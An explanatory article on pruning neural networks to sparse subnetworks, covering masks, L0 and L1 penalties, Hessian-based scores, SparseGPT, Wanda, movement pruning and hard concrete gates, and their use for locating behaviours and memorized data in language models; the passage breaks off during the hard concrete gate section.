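# Pruning neural networks to sparse subnetworks, and its use for locating behaviour

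## What a subnetwork is and what pruning was for

Pruning removes parts of a neural network while leaving its performance on some task largely intact. Engineers developed it to make networks smaller, so that they need less memory and computing power to run. Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2023), in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*, trace the research back to 1988 and explain the need for it by the size of modern networks. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has over 23 million adjustable numbers and takes up about 95 megabytes, while the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion such numbers. Cars and phones have little memory and computing power to spare for networks this large. More recently, researchers have also used pruning to find out which parts of a network a particular behaviour depends on, rather than to obtain a smaller network.

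### The parts of a transformer

A neural network's weights are its adjustable numbers. They are arranged in matrices, and the network computes its output by multiplying a list of input numbers by one matrix after another, with a simple nonlinear function in between. Training changes the weights in many small steps to bring the output closer to the desired one. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that could come next.

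Nearly all present language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token position, a transformer carries a list of numbers from the bottom of the stack to the top. This list is the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token itself, and every layer adds two terms to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

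stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

The stream at any depth is therefore a running sum of everything the earlier layers have added, and an experimenter can remove one term and see how the final output changes. Removing a term can also change the terms that later layers add, since they compute them from the altered stream.

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give the others, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result to the stream.

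The feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies its input x by a matrix W, applies a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the resulting hidden layer h by a second matrix V:

h = σ(Wx)

output = Vh = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is column i of V. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, define a neuron as one coordinate hᵢ of the hidden layer. Its value varies with the input and scales a fixed vector vᵢ, and the result is added to the residual stream. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that "neuron" can also refer more loosely to a single dimension of any activation, but uses it for a coordinate of the same hidden layer. Many newer models use a third matrix to compute h, but the sum has the same form. *Weight Patching* (2026)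 accordingly treats both heads and neurons as units that each add their own term to the residual stream.

### Masks, subnetworks and ablation

A mask is a list of numbers, one per part, that multiply the parts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, write a block made of K heads or K neurons as

output = m₁f₁(x) + m₂f₂(x) + … + m_K f_K(x)

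where f₁ to f_K are the contributions of the parts. A mask value of 1 keeps a part and 0 removes it. What remains is a subnetwork. Masking does not change the weights of the parts that stay, so one trained network contains a great many subnetworks.

Sparsity is the share of parts that the mask removes. A mask that keeps 3 heads out of 12 has a sparsity of 75%. The same sparsity may mean different things in different papers, because Huang and colleagues count heads and neurons, while others count individual weights.

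Setting a mask value to zero is one form of ablation, which means replacing a part's output with a value that does not depend on the current input in the usual way. Setting the mask value for neuron i to zero removes the term hᵢvᵢ from the sum. An experimenter can instead substitute the part's average output over many texts, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same part.

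Task loss measures how well a subnetwork still works. It is the network's average error on the data of one task, computed the same way as in training. For a language model, the error at one token is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives an error of 2.30. Many papers report perplexity, the exponential of the average error, so a loss of 2.30 becomes a perplexity of 10. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity.

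### The pruning objective

Keeping fewer parts tends to raise the task loss. The usual formulation puts both concerns into one quantity:

minimize over m:  L(m) + λ · (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ),  with every mᵢ either 0 or 1

L(m) is the task loss of the masked network, the sum in brackets is the number of parts kept, and λ is the amount each kept part adds to the objective, in units of loss. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) gave an objective of this form for training a network's weights and mask together. Huang and colleagues freeze the trained weights and search over the mask alone, as localization does. The second term is called an L0 penalty, after the mathematical name for the number of nonzero entries in a list. Unlike other common penalties, which grow with the size of the weights and so push all of them towards zero, it adds a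 fixed λ for each kept part and does not shrink the weights that remain.

Suppose a network with 12 heads has a loss of 2.00, its best subnetwork of five heads has a loss of 2.10, and its best subnetwork of two heads has a loss of 2.60. At λ = 0.05, adding λ for each head gives totals of 2.60, 2.35 and 2.70, so the five-head subnetwork is best. At λ = 0.01, the totals are 2.12, 2.15 and 2.62, so it is best to prune nothing. It is hard to predict which λ will produce a given sparsity, so an engineer with a fixed memory budget may prefer to set the size directly. Cheng and colleagues do this by seeking the lowest loss that a network can reach with at most k nonzero weights.

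In general, the only sure way to find the best mask is to try them all. Each part is either in or out, so n parts give 2ⁿ masks. *On sparse regression, Lp-regularization, and automated model discovery* (2023) works through a small case, a model with eight possible terms, which has 2⁸ − 1 = 255 versions with at least one term. Twelve heads give 2¹² = 4,096 masks, which would take about 68 minutes to evaluate at one second each.

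A network with 10,000 parts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible masks, or about 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰. A machine testing a billion masks per second for the age of the universe would cover fewer than 10²⁷. Fixing the size of the subnetwork beforehand hardly helps, because there are still about 6.5 × 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 parts out of 10,000. Real cases are larger. Huang and colleagues mask only whole heads and neurons in LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, but the mask they optimize still has about 350,000 entries.

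Testing the parts one at a time takes only n evaluations, but it misses interactions between them. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one barely raises the loss, so both seem dispensable, but removing both may ruin the output. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, does not apply directly either, because it uses the slope of the loss, and the loss has no slope with respect to a mask value that can only be 0 or 1. Practical methods therefore use approximations. Some give each part an importance score, an estimate of how much the loss would rise without it, and others let the mask values vary continuously so that gradient descent can learn them.

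### Removing single weights or whole units

Unstructured pruning removes single weights anywhere in the matrices, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. Unstructured pruning allows more choice in what to remove, so it usually does less damage at the same sparsity, but it speeds up the network much less.

This is because graphics processors, on which most language models run, are fast at multiplying full rectangular blocks of numbers. If an engineer sets half the entries of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix to zero at scattered places, the matrix still measures 1,000 × 1,000, and an ordinary multiplication routine takes as long to process the zeros as the other entries. A special routine can skip the zeros, but then the computer has to store the positions of the nonzero weights as well as their values. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) lists this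 extra memory as a drawback of unstructured pruning, along with lower efficiency on modern hardware.

Removing a neuron deletes a whole row of W and a whole column of V. Removing 500 of 1,000 neurons halves the size of each matrix, leaving two smaller full matrices that any processor multiplies in less time. Huang and colleagues measured the speedup for LLaMA-7B on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. With 20% of heads and neurons removed, the model served 14.75 requests per second instead of 10.88, a speedup of 1.36 times. With 50% removed, the speedup was 2.20 times. Mean accuracy on a set of benchmarks fell from 65.96% to 64.13% with 20% removed and to 56.07% with 50% removed. The speedup also depends on the hardware. A 13-billion-weight model on a B200, a data-centre processor, ran only 1.42 times as fast with half its units removed.

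*NIRVANA* (2025) compares the two kinds on Llama-3.1-8B at 50% sparsity. SparseGPT, an unstructured method, reached a perplexity of 30.15 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but did not speed up the model. The paper's own structured method reached a much worse 48.94 but made the model faster on general-purpose processors. SparseGPT also took about 600 seconds to prune the model, while the structured method took under two, so the gap in perplexity may not come entirely from the choice of unit.

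Semi-structured pruning is a compromise that most commonly removes two weights from every group of four, a pattern regular enough for chip makers to support. According to *SpenseGPT* (2026), NVIDIA, AMD and Meta all have hardware that exploits the pattern, but accuracy still drops noticeably without a good deal of further training.

### Compression and localization

Engineers who prune a model to compress it want a smaller model that works as well as the original across everything its users do with it. They judge the result by its speed, memory use and accuracy, not by which parts remain. They often retrain the remaining parts to recover lost accuracy.

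Localization means identifying the parts of a network responsible for a given behaviour. The researcher measures the loss only on examples of that behaviour, such as the completion of one memorized paragraph, and obtains a list of parts. Nobody needs to run the subnetwork after the experiment, so the hardware argument for structured pruning no longer applies. A researcher may still prefer whole neurons or heads, because a short list of them is easier to study than many scattered weights. Researchers call the result a circuit if it also includes the connections between the parts.

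Some parts of a network that compression must keep are of no interest for localization. Every output of a language model depends on the table that turns tokens into vectors, so a compressed model must keep it, but Chang and colleagues exclude it from their search because it is not specific to any one text. The choice of data also affects the two uses differently. Huang and colleagues found that masks learned on instruction-style text generally performed worse than masks learned on educational web pages, and they suspect that instruction-style text favours behaviours that do not carry over to ordinary text. This sensitivity to the data is a flaw in compression, but localization requires it, because a mask could not locate anything if every behaviour led to the same one.

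One practical reason to locate a behaviour in a network is to remove private information. Language models memorize some of their training text, and Chang and colleagues recall that GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, could reproduce private contact details word for word. Deleting the details from the training data and retraining would remove them, but Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, consider this infeasible for current models because of the cost. If a developer knew which parts of the model produce the details, it might be enough to change only those parts, which Chang and colleagues call "neural surgery". *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (2024) searched for a small set of neurons tied to personal information for this purpose. The paper acknowledges that its experiments did not extend to very large models and that its tests of whether the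 method reduces leakage were preliminary.

Boglioni and colleagues tested how much it helps to know where a model stores the information to be erased. They trained models of one and seven billion weights to store details about invented people in weights chosen beforehand, so they knew where the details were. Existing methods for making a model forget did well when judged by the model's output, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the supposedly forgotten details. When the researchers supplied the correct weights, even a simple method erased the details and withstood the attacks much better.

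That result covers facts planted in weights that the experimenters had picked, so it may not carry over to behaviours that arose in ordinary training. Barez and colleagues warn that finding and causally validating a mechanism does not by itself give reliable control over the behaviour. The simple method also relied on a list of the relevant weights, which a developer facing a real leak would first have to find.

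## Scoring parts one at a time

The oldest way to avoid searching through every mask is to score each part's importance and remove the lowest-scoring parts. Measuring how much the loss rises when each weight is removed takes a separate evaluation for every weight. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989) considered this too laborious even for a network with about 2,600 parameters, so in *Optimal Brain Damage* they predicted the rise from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights.

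### Optimal Brain Damage

Suppose each weight wᵢ changes by a small amount dᵢ. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point, gives the resulting change in the loss L:

change in L = Σ gᵢdᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢᵢdᵢ² + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ (for i ≠ j) + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i. Hᵢᵢ is the curvature, the rate at which that slope changes as weight i moves. The cross term Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. These second derivatives make up the Hessian matrix, H.

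Le Cun and colleagues simplified the expansion with three assumptions:

- Training has reached a minimum of the loss, so every slope gᵢ is zero.
- The loss is nearly quadratic around that minimum, so the higher-order terms are negligible.
- Deleting several weights raises the loss by the sum of what each deletion would do alone, so the cross terms are negligible too.

Only the curvature terms remain. Deleting a weight changes it by dᵢ = −wᵢ, which gives

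score of weight i = ½ Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

or half the curvature times the squared weight. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 1000 scores ½ × 1000 × 0.01 = 5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 1 scores 0.5. An engineer who prunes by size would remove the smaller weight, and the loss would rise ten times as much as it had to.

Ignoring the cross terms makes the method practical. The full Hessian of the 2,600-number network has about 6.5 million entries, but computing only the curvatures takes about as much computation as computing the slopes. The procedure is to train the network, score the weights, delete some of the lowest-scoring ones, retrain, and repeat.

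Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes. Deleting weights by score raised the loss much less than deleting them by size. The predicted rise agreed well with the actual one for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights, after which the neglected terms began to matter. With retraining, they could delete about 60% with almost no change in performance on training or test data. By examining the scores in an earlier network with 10,000 adjustable numbers, they also found that they could remove its entire second-to-last layer. The squared error on new digits rose by 50%, yet the network misclassified fewer of them, so a part can matter to the loss without helping the behaviour an engineer cares about.

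### Optimal Brain Surgeon

A few years later, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the cross terms. In every problem they examined, many of these terms were about as large as the curvatures. They also let the remaining weights move to make up for the deleted one. Minimizing the rise in loss, on the condition that weight q ends at zero, gives

score of weight q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

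change in all weights = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × column q of H⁻¹

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. If all cross terms are zero, [H⁻¹]_qq equals 1/H_qq, and the score reduces to that of Optimal Brain Damage.

If two weights both equal 1, each with a curvature of 1, and the cross term between them is 0.9, Optimal Brain Damage scores each at 0.5 and predicts that deleting both raises the loss by 1.0. The actual rise is 1.9, because the cross term adds 0.9. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes one weight and raises the other from 1 to 1.9. This increases the loss by only 0.095, because the two weights have nearly the same effect and one can compensate for the loss of the other.

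Hassibi and Stork demonstrated the difference on a nine-weight network trained to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Pruning by size and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a weight the network needed, and retraining could not bring the error back to zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and reached zero error without retraining. On one artificial problem built from logical rules, it also cut a network from 58 weights to 14 while keeping perfect accuracy. Hassibi and Stork pointed out that a researcher could recover the rules from a network this small, which was an early argument for pruning networks to understand them.

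### Pruning by size, and scores from the slope

The number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of weights. For AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights, that is about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ entries. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015) returned to magnitude pruning, which scores each weight by its absolute value. This ranks weights the same way Optimal Brain Damage would if all curvatures were equal.

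They trained the network, removed every weight below a threshold, retrained the rest, and repeated the cycle. AlexNet shrank from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy, and VGG-16, a larger classifier, from 138 million to 10.3 million. Without retraining, they could remove only about half of AlexNet's weights before accuracy fell. Retraining repaired enough wrong deletions to restore the accuracy of these much larger networks, although Hassibi and Stork had called it "simply wishful thinking" to expect it to repair many. Retraining AlexNet took 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, still ranks magnitude pruning among the simplest and most effective schemes.

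In the same experiments, pruning one small digit classifier had the unplanned result of removing far more first-layer weights connected to pixels at the edges of the image than to pixels in the middle, where the digits are. Most of the surviving first-layer weights were connected to the middle pixels.

Another score uses the slope term that Le Cun and colleagues dropped. If the loss has slope g with respect to a weight w, setting w to zero changes the loss by about −gw, so |gw| estimates the weight's importance. Cheng and colleagues describe SNIP, a method that applies this score before training, when the slopes are far from zero. At the end of training the average slope is close to zero, but the slopes for individual examples generally are not, so researchers can still get useful scores by computing |gw| for each example and adding up the results.

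### SparseGPT and Wanda

Retraining after pruning takes a great deal of computation for a model with billions of weights, and without it magnitude pruning fails badly on large language models. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, found that magnitude pruning could remove only about 10% of the 175 billion weights in the language model OPT-175B before its performance suffered. At 50%, the model's perplexity on WikiText rose from 8.35 to about 43,000.

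SparseGPT avoids retraining by pruning each weight matrix separately. Instead of the loss of the whole model, it tries to preserve the output of that one matrix on a small sample of text:

minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖²

where X holds the inputs to the matrix W, and Ŵ is the pruned matrix. This error is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula involves no approximation when one weight is removed from a row. The Hessian is also much smaller. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs it has about 17 million entries, and it starts out the same for every row, because it depends only on X.

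However, the rows soon need different inverses because each loses different weights. Frantar and Alistarh solved this by processing the columns from left to right and compensating for each deletion only with weights further to the right. At any column, every row then has the same set of adjustable weights, so all rows can share one inverse. Pruning OPT-175B this way took about four hours on a single processor. At 50% sparsity, its perplexity was 8.21, slightly better than the original model's, although Frantar and Alistarh consider the improvement specific to that dataset. Pruning harmed smaller models in the same family more.

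Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, replaced this calculation with a much simpler score, which they called Wanda:

score of a weight = |weight| × typical size of its input

The size of the input is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values over the sample text. A weight of 0.1 with an input of size 100 scores 10, while a weight of 1 with an input of size 1 scores 1. In language models with more than roughly six billion weights, a few coordinates have values about 100 times larger than the rest, and setting those coordinates to zero seriously damages the model. Magnitude pruning does not use the inputs, so it can remove small weights that multiply these large values.

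Wanda compares each weight only with others that feed the same output, and leaves the surviving weights unchanged. Sun and colleagues showed that SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of Wanda's when the cross terms and the small constant that stabilizes the inverse are dropped. They therefore described Wanda as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage, applied to each neuron's output instead of the network's loss.

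Wanda's simpler scoring preserved accuracy about as well as SparseGPT's. At 50% sparsity, LLaMA-7B's mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 59.99% to 54.94% with SparseGPT, 54.21% with Wanda and 46.94% with magnitude pruning. LLaMA-65B's fell from 66.97% to 66.30% with SparseGPT, 66.67% with Wanda and 62.74% with magnitude pruning. Wanda's scores were also up to 300 times faster to compute than SparseGPT's.

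### What pruning costs and gains in 2026

SparseGPT and Wanda can remove half the weights at little cost in accuracy from the largest of these 2023 models, but scattered zeros do little for speed on ordinary hardware. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, compared several kinds of pruning on Llama-3.1-8B with the same software and graphics card. They timed the processing of a prompt separately from the generation of new tokens, since the two make different demands on the hardware. At 50% sparsity they found:

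| What is removed | Perplexity | Accuracy gap | Prompt speedup | Generation speedup |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 7.54 | 0% | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Whole layers or blocks | 33.93 | 30.28% | 1.88× | 1.91× |
| Heads and neurons | 19.80 | 26.10% | 1.77× | 1.70× |
| Layers or blocks, chosen separately for each token | 13.14 | 15.44% | 1.44× | 1.10× |
| Two weights in every four | 11.45 | 10.67% | 1.08× | 1.14× |

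Accuracy held up best with the two-in-four pattern, for which the GPU has special circuits, but the model ran only about a tenth faster. The multiplications took less time, but the operations around them took longer, and this overhead nearly quadrupled during generation. Removing whole layers or blocks gave almost the full twofold speedup but reduced accuracy the most. Removing only 12.5% of the layers or blocks did less harm, making the model 1.12 times as fast with a 2.76% loss in quality.

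The comparison does not show how accurate a model pruned by SparseGPT or Wanda would be, because the two-in-four mask came from MaskLLM, a method that learns its masks, and the other pruned models in the table were trained further. Hu and colleagues also left out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Engineers who need a smaller model are often willing to retrain it after pruning. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), for example, describes a Polish language model made by structured pruning followed by distillation, in which the smaller model learns to imitate the larger one.

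### Two neurons that do the same work

As with any one-at-a-time test, parts that duplicate each other can mislead these scores. Consider a network with the output

output = min(1, h₁ + h₂)

where the neurons h₁ and h₂ both have the value 1. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the loss is the squared error.

| Neurons kept | Output | Loss | Loss + 0.1 per neuron kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| h₁ and h₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
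| h₁ only | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| h₂ only | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Suppose a network's output needs one of two neurons, and either is enough. Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, so both score zero. Removing every part that scores zero then deletes both neurons and destroys the output.

Scores based on derivatives fail in the same way. With both neurons at 1, their sum is 2, well above the limit of 1, so a small change in either neuron has no effect on the output. The slopes, curvatures and cross terms are all zero, so keeping the cross terms, as Hassibi and Stork did, does not help here.

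Scoring again after each removal avoids removing both h₁ and h₂. Once h₁ is gone, removing h₂ raises the loss from 0 to 1, so h₂ now has a high score. This is enough for compression, where it does not matter which of the two remains. But it would mislead a researcher trying to find the neurons behind the output, since h₂ would appear essential and h₁ useless only because h₁ was removed first. Chang and colleagues nevertheless include one-at-a-time removal as a baseline in their search for neurons that hold memorized text.

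The last column of the table applies an L0 penalty of 0.1 for each neuron kept. The lowest total is 0.1, reached by keeping either h₁ or h₂ alone. Methods that learn all the mask values together minimize this kind of objective and can avoid deleting both neurons. However, two runs may keep different neurons, and neither result alone is enough to tell that the other neuron would have worked equally well.

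### Pruning to preserve one feature

The same scores can measure a part's importance for something other than the task loss. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, used them to find the parts of a convolutional image classifier that compute one internal feature. Each layer of a convolutional network consists of filters. A filter responds to some visual pattern and produces a map of where that pattern occurs in the image. To do this, it combines the maps from the layer below, using a separate small grid of weights, called a kernel, for each map. A kernel therefore acts as a connection between two filters.

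Hamblin and colleagues replaced the loss with f, the activation of the chosen filter, and scored each kernel by

average of |a × ∂f/∂a|

where a runs over the values in the map that the kernel produces, and ∂f/∂a is the slope of f with respect to a. They added the scores over many images and kept the highest-scoring kernels. They did not retrain the network, because they wanted a circuit that already existed inside it.

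They tested this score on 60 filters in each of five networks, using 2,000 images, and measured how closely each filter's activations in the pruned network correlated with the originals. Slope-based scores preserved the features better than magnitude pruning, since a large weight may serve some other feature. A variant that scored and pruned in repeated rounds, to measure importance in the sparse network instead of the full one, did about as well as scoring once. The correlations were computed on the same images as the scores, so they do not show how well the circuits work on new images.

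Some of the circuits were small enough to draw in full. For one AlexNet filter, 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to it were enough to produce activations highly correlated with the original ones. The strongest connections in this circuit showed that the filter mainly detected a magenta dot to the right of centre, although a synthetic image generated to excite the original filter had suggested something complicated.

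Pruning for particular images also helped separate functions within one filter. A filter in another version of AlexNet responded both to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues pruned once to preserve its response to the dogs and once to preserve its response to the cylinders. As they removed more kernels, each circuit stopped responding to the other category well before it stopped responding to its own. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. When the researchers divided the same images at random into two mixed groups, the resulting circuits overlapped heavily and worked equally well on both groups, so the separation depended on the content of the images.

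They then used images of single arcs to analyse a filter that responded to concentric circles. A circuit pruned to preserve the response to one arc still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same angle, but not to arcs at other angles. A circuit for a different angle shared fewer than a tenth of its kernels with the first. The filter therefore seems to detect circles by combining separate detectors for differently angled arcs.

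These circuits are sufficient, meaning that they can produce the responses they preserve without the removed kernels. They may not be necessary, because some of the removed kernels could produce the same responses, just as h₁ could replace h₂. Testing for necessity requires removing the highest-scoring parts instead. *ConceptPrune* (2024) does this in image generators, using Wanda to score the weights for a concept and deleting the top-scoring ones so that the model can no longer generate it.

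## Learning which parts to keep by gradient descent

Gradient descent can learn all the mask values together if they vary smoothly during training, but they must end at 0 or 1.

### An L1 penalty on scaling factors

An early method of this kind, Network Slimming, used numbers that most image classifiers already had. Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, started from batch normalization, a step that shifts and rescales each filter's output to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the current batch of images. The step then computes

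output = c · x̂ + d

where x̂ is the normalized output, and c and d are learned numbers. The scaling factor c multiplies the filter's whole normalized output, so it can serve as an adjustable mask value. Normalization also makes its size meaningful. Without it, doubling a filter's weights and halving its factor would leave the output unchanged, and a small factor would not indicate an unimportant filter.

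Liu and colleagues trained the weights and factors together with an added cost:

minimize L + λ · (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ|)

This is an L1 penalty, which gradient descent can reduce because, unlike an L0 penalty, it has a slope everywhere except at zero. After training, they removed a chosen percentage of the network's filters, starting with those that had the smallest factors, and trained the rest further. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, removing 70% of the filters cut a VGG classifier from 20.0 million weights to 2.3 million and changed its error from 6.34% to 6.20%.

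The drawback of the L1 penalty is that it pulls on every factor with the same force, however important the filter is. Suppose the loss depends on one factor as ½k(c − 1)², so that the best value without a penalty is 1 and k is the curvature. With an L1 penalty, the best value becomes 1 − λ/k, or zero if that is negative. An L0 penalty leaves the factor at 1 unless removing the part costs less than λ. For three such parts, the results are:

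| Curvature k | Rise in loss if removed | Factor under L1, λ = 0.3 | Factor under L0, λ = 0.15 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The L1 penalty leaves the middle part at a quarter of its strength, and someone still has to decide whether to keep it. Real networks have thousands of such cases. When Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.0001, almost all the factors in their VGG network fell in a small region near zero. *Neuron-level Structured Pruning using Polarization Regularizer* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the factors of a similar network were packed densely around the pruning threshold, with no gap between the filters to remove and the filters to keep.

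*A Proximal Algorithm for Network Slimming* (2023) alternates ordinary training with soft thresholding, which moves every scaling factor towards zero by a fixed amount and sets it to exactly zero if that step would take it past zero. This produces true zeros but still shrinks the factors that survive.

Zhuang and colleagues changed the penalty itself. They confined the factors to a range from 0 to a and used

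t · Σ|cᵢ| − Σ|cᵢ − average of all c|

The second sum lowers the penalty when factors lie far from their average, which pushes them to the two ends of the range. Zhuang and colleagues proved that, for t between −2 and 2, the penalty on its own is lowest when a share ½ − t/4 of the factors equals a and the rest equal zero. At t = 1.2, that share is a fifth. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they removed 54% of the arithmetic in ResNet-50 and lost 0.52 percentage points of accuracy, while Network Slimming removed 53% and lost 1.27 points.

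Separating the factors more clearly does not ensure that pruning keeps the right filters. In *Receding Neuron Importances for Structured Pruning*, Suteu and Guo (2022) designed a penalty that weakens as a factor grows, so it mainly suppresses the unimportant filters. With 90% of filters removed from a VGG network on CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10, it beat the other learned penalties by about 30 percentage points. On ImageNet, however, it did worse than a baseline that used no sparsity penalty and removed the same percentage of filters from every layer. They attribute this to using one threshold for the whole network, which can remove too much from the wrong layers.

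### The straight-through estimator and movement pruning

Another approach uses a mask of exact zeros and ones from the start. Each part has an adjustable score, and the mask keeps the part if its score is above a threshold or among the k highest. Changing a score slightly usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the true slope of the loss with respect to the score is zero. The straight-through estimator computes the output with the hard mask, but calculates the slope as if the mask value were equal to the score. The score then moves in the direction that would lower the loss if the mask value could change slightly.

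Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020), in *Movement Pruning*, applied this to the weights of a language model during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to one task. For a weight W that multiplies an input x and contributes to an output a, the slope for the score is

slope for score = (∂L/∂a) · W · x

The slope for the weight itself is (∂L/∂a) · x when the mask keeps it. The score's slope is therefore W times the weight's slope. Adding up the updates gives

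score = −(learning rate) × sum over training steps of W · ∂L/∂W

This sum grows when training moves a weight away from zero and falls when it moves the weight towards zero. If a weight of 0.2 has a slope of −1, gradient descent increases the weight, and the score rises by 0.2 times the learning rate. If a weight of 2 has a slope of +1, gradient descent shrinks it, and the score falls by 2 times the learning rate. Magnitude pruning would keep the larger weight, while movement pruning favours the smaller one. Weights outside the current mask also receive score updates, so they can return.

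Sanh and colleagues tested the method on BERT, a language model from 2018, using about 84 million of its weights. They also tried a soft version, which keeps every weight above a fixed threshold and uses a penalty to push the scores down. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, they measured the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Share of weights kept | Magnitude pruning | L0 training | Movement pruning | Soft movement pruning |
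|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| 10% | 78.5 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| 3% | 54.5 | 73.3 | 76.3 | 79.9 |

When more than 70% of the weights remained, magnitude pruning did best. Sanh and colleagues attribute its failure at high sparsity to how little the weights change during fine-tuning. The smallest weights before fine-tuning are mostly still the smallest afterwards, so magnitude pruning removes nearly the same weights whatever the task. The score update, by contrast, depends on the task's data. It also works when the weights are frozen, because it needs only the gradient with respect to the mask. Sanh and colleagues cite earlier work that learned scores over fixed weights in image classifiers.

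The straight-through estimator can mislead training because it uses the slope at the current mask to predict the effect of a full jump between 0 and 1. Louizos and colleagues object that this biases the gradients. The earlier example of two duplicate neurons shows how training can fail as a result. Suppose the mask has already removed h₂, and h₁ alone brings the output to its correct value of 1. The squared error and its slope are both zero, but an L0 penalty of 0.1 keeps lowering the score of h₁. Once the score crosses the threshold, the error jumps to 1 and its slope becomes −2, which pushes the score back up. A step up is 19 times as large as a step down, so h₁ drops out for one step in every twenty and the mask never settles. If training stops on that step, the subnetwork does not work. Fixing the number of parts to keep would prevent this particular failure.

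### Averaging over random masks

Louizos and colleagues made the mask random, which gives the loss a meaningful slope. Suppose each part stays in with its own probability p, and the aim is to minimize the average loss over all the random masks plus λ for each part kept on average. For the two duplicate neurons, the loss is 1 only when both are out, so the objective is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + 0.1 · (p₁ + p₂)

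This changes smoothly with both probabilities. Its slope with respect to p₁ is 0.1 − (1 − p₂). The slope is −0.4 when h₂ is present half the time, so gradient descent raises p₁, and +0.1 when h₂ is always present, so gradient descent lowers p₁. One neuron therefore ends up with a probability of 1 and the other with 0. If both start with the same probability, they can stall at 0.9 each, but the randomness of training pushes them apart. The starting values and the random draws determine which neuron is kept.

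With many parts, a computer cannot add up the loss over every mask, so it has to draw masks at random. But a drawn value of 0 or 1 again has no slope with respect to p. Some estimators don't need that slope, but their updates are very noisy. The concrete distribution, which other researchers proposed in 2016, replaces the coin flip with a random number that usually lies close to 0 or 1 and varies smoothly with the distribution's settings. But this number is never exactly zero, so no part is fully removed during training.

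### The hard concrete gate

Louizos and colleagues solved this by stretching the concrete distribution beyond 0 and 1 and cutting off the ends. To draw one gate, the program first draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1. It then computes

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

s̄ = s · (ζ − γ) + γ

z = min(1, max(0, s̄))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the location log α separately for each part, and a higher location makes large gate values more likely. The temperature β controls how strongly the values of s gather near 0 and 1, with lower temperatures bringing them closer to a coin flip. The second line stretches s to the interval from γ to ζ, and the third clips it to give the gate z. Louizos and colleagues used β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, so the stretch is s̄ = 1.2s − 0.1. With log α = 0, four draws would give:

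| u | s | After stretching | Gate z |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1 |

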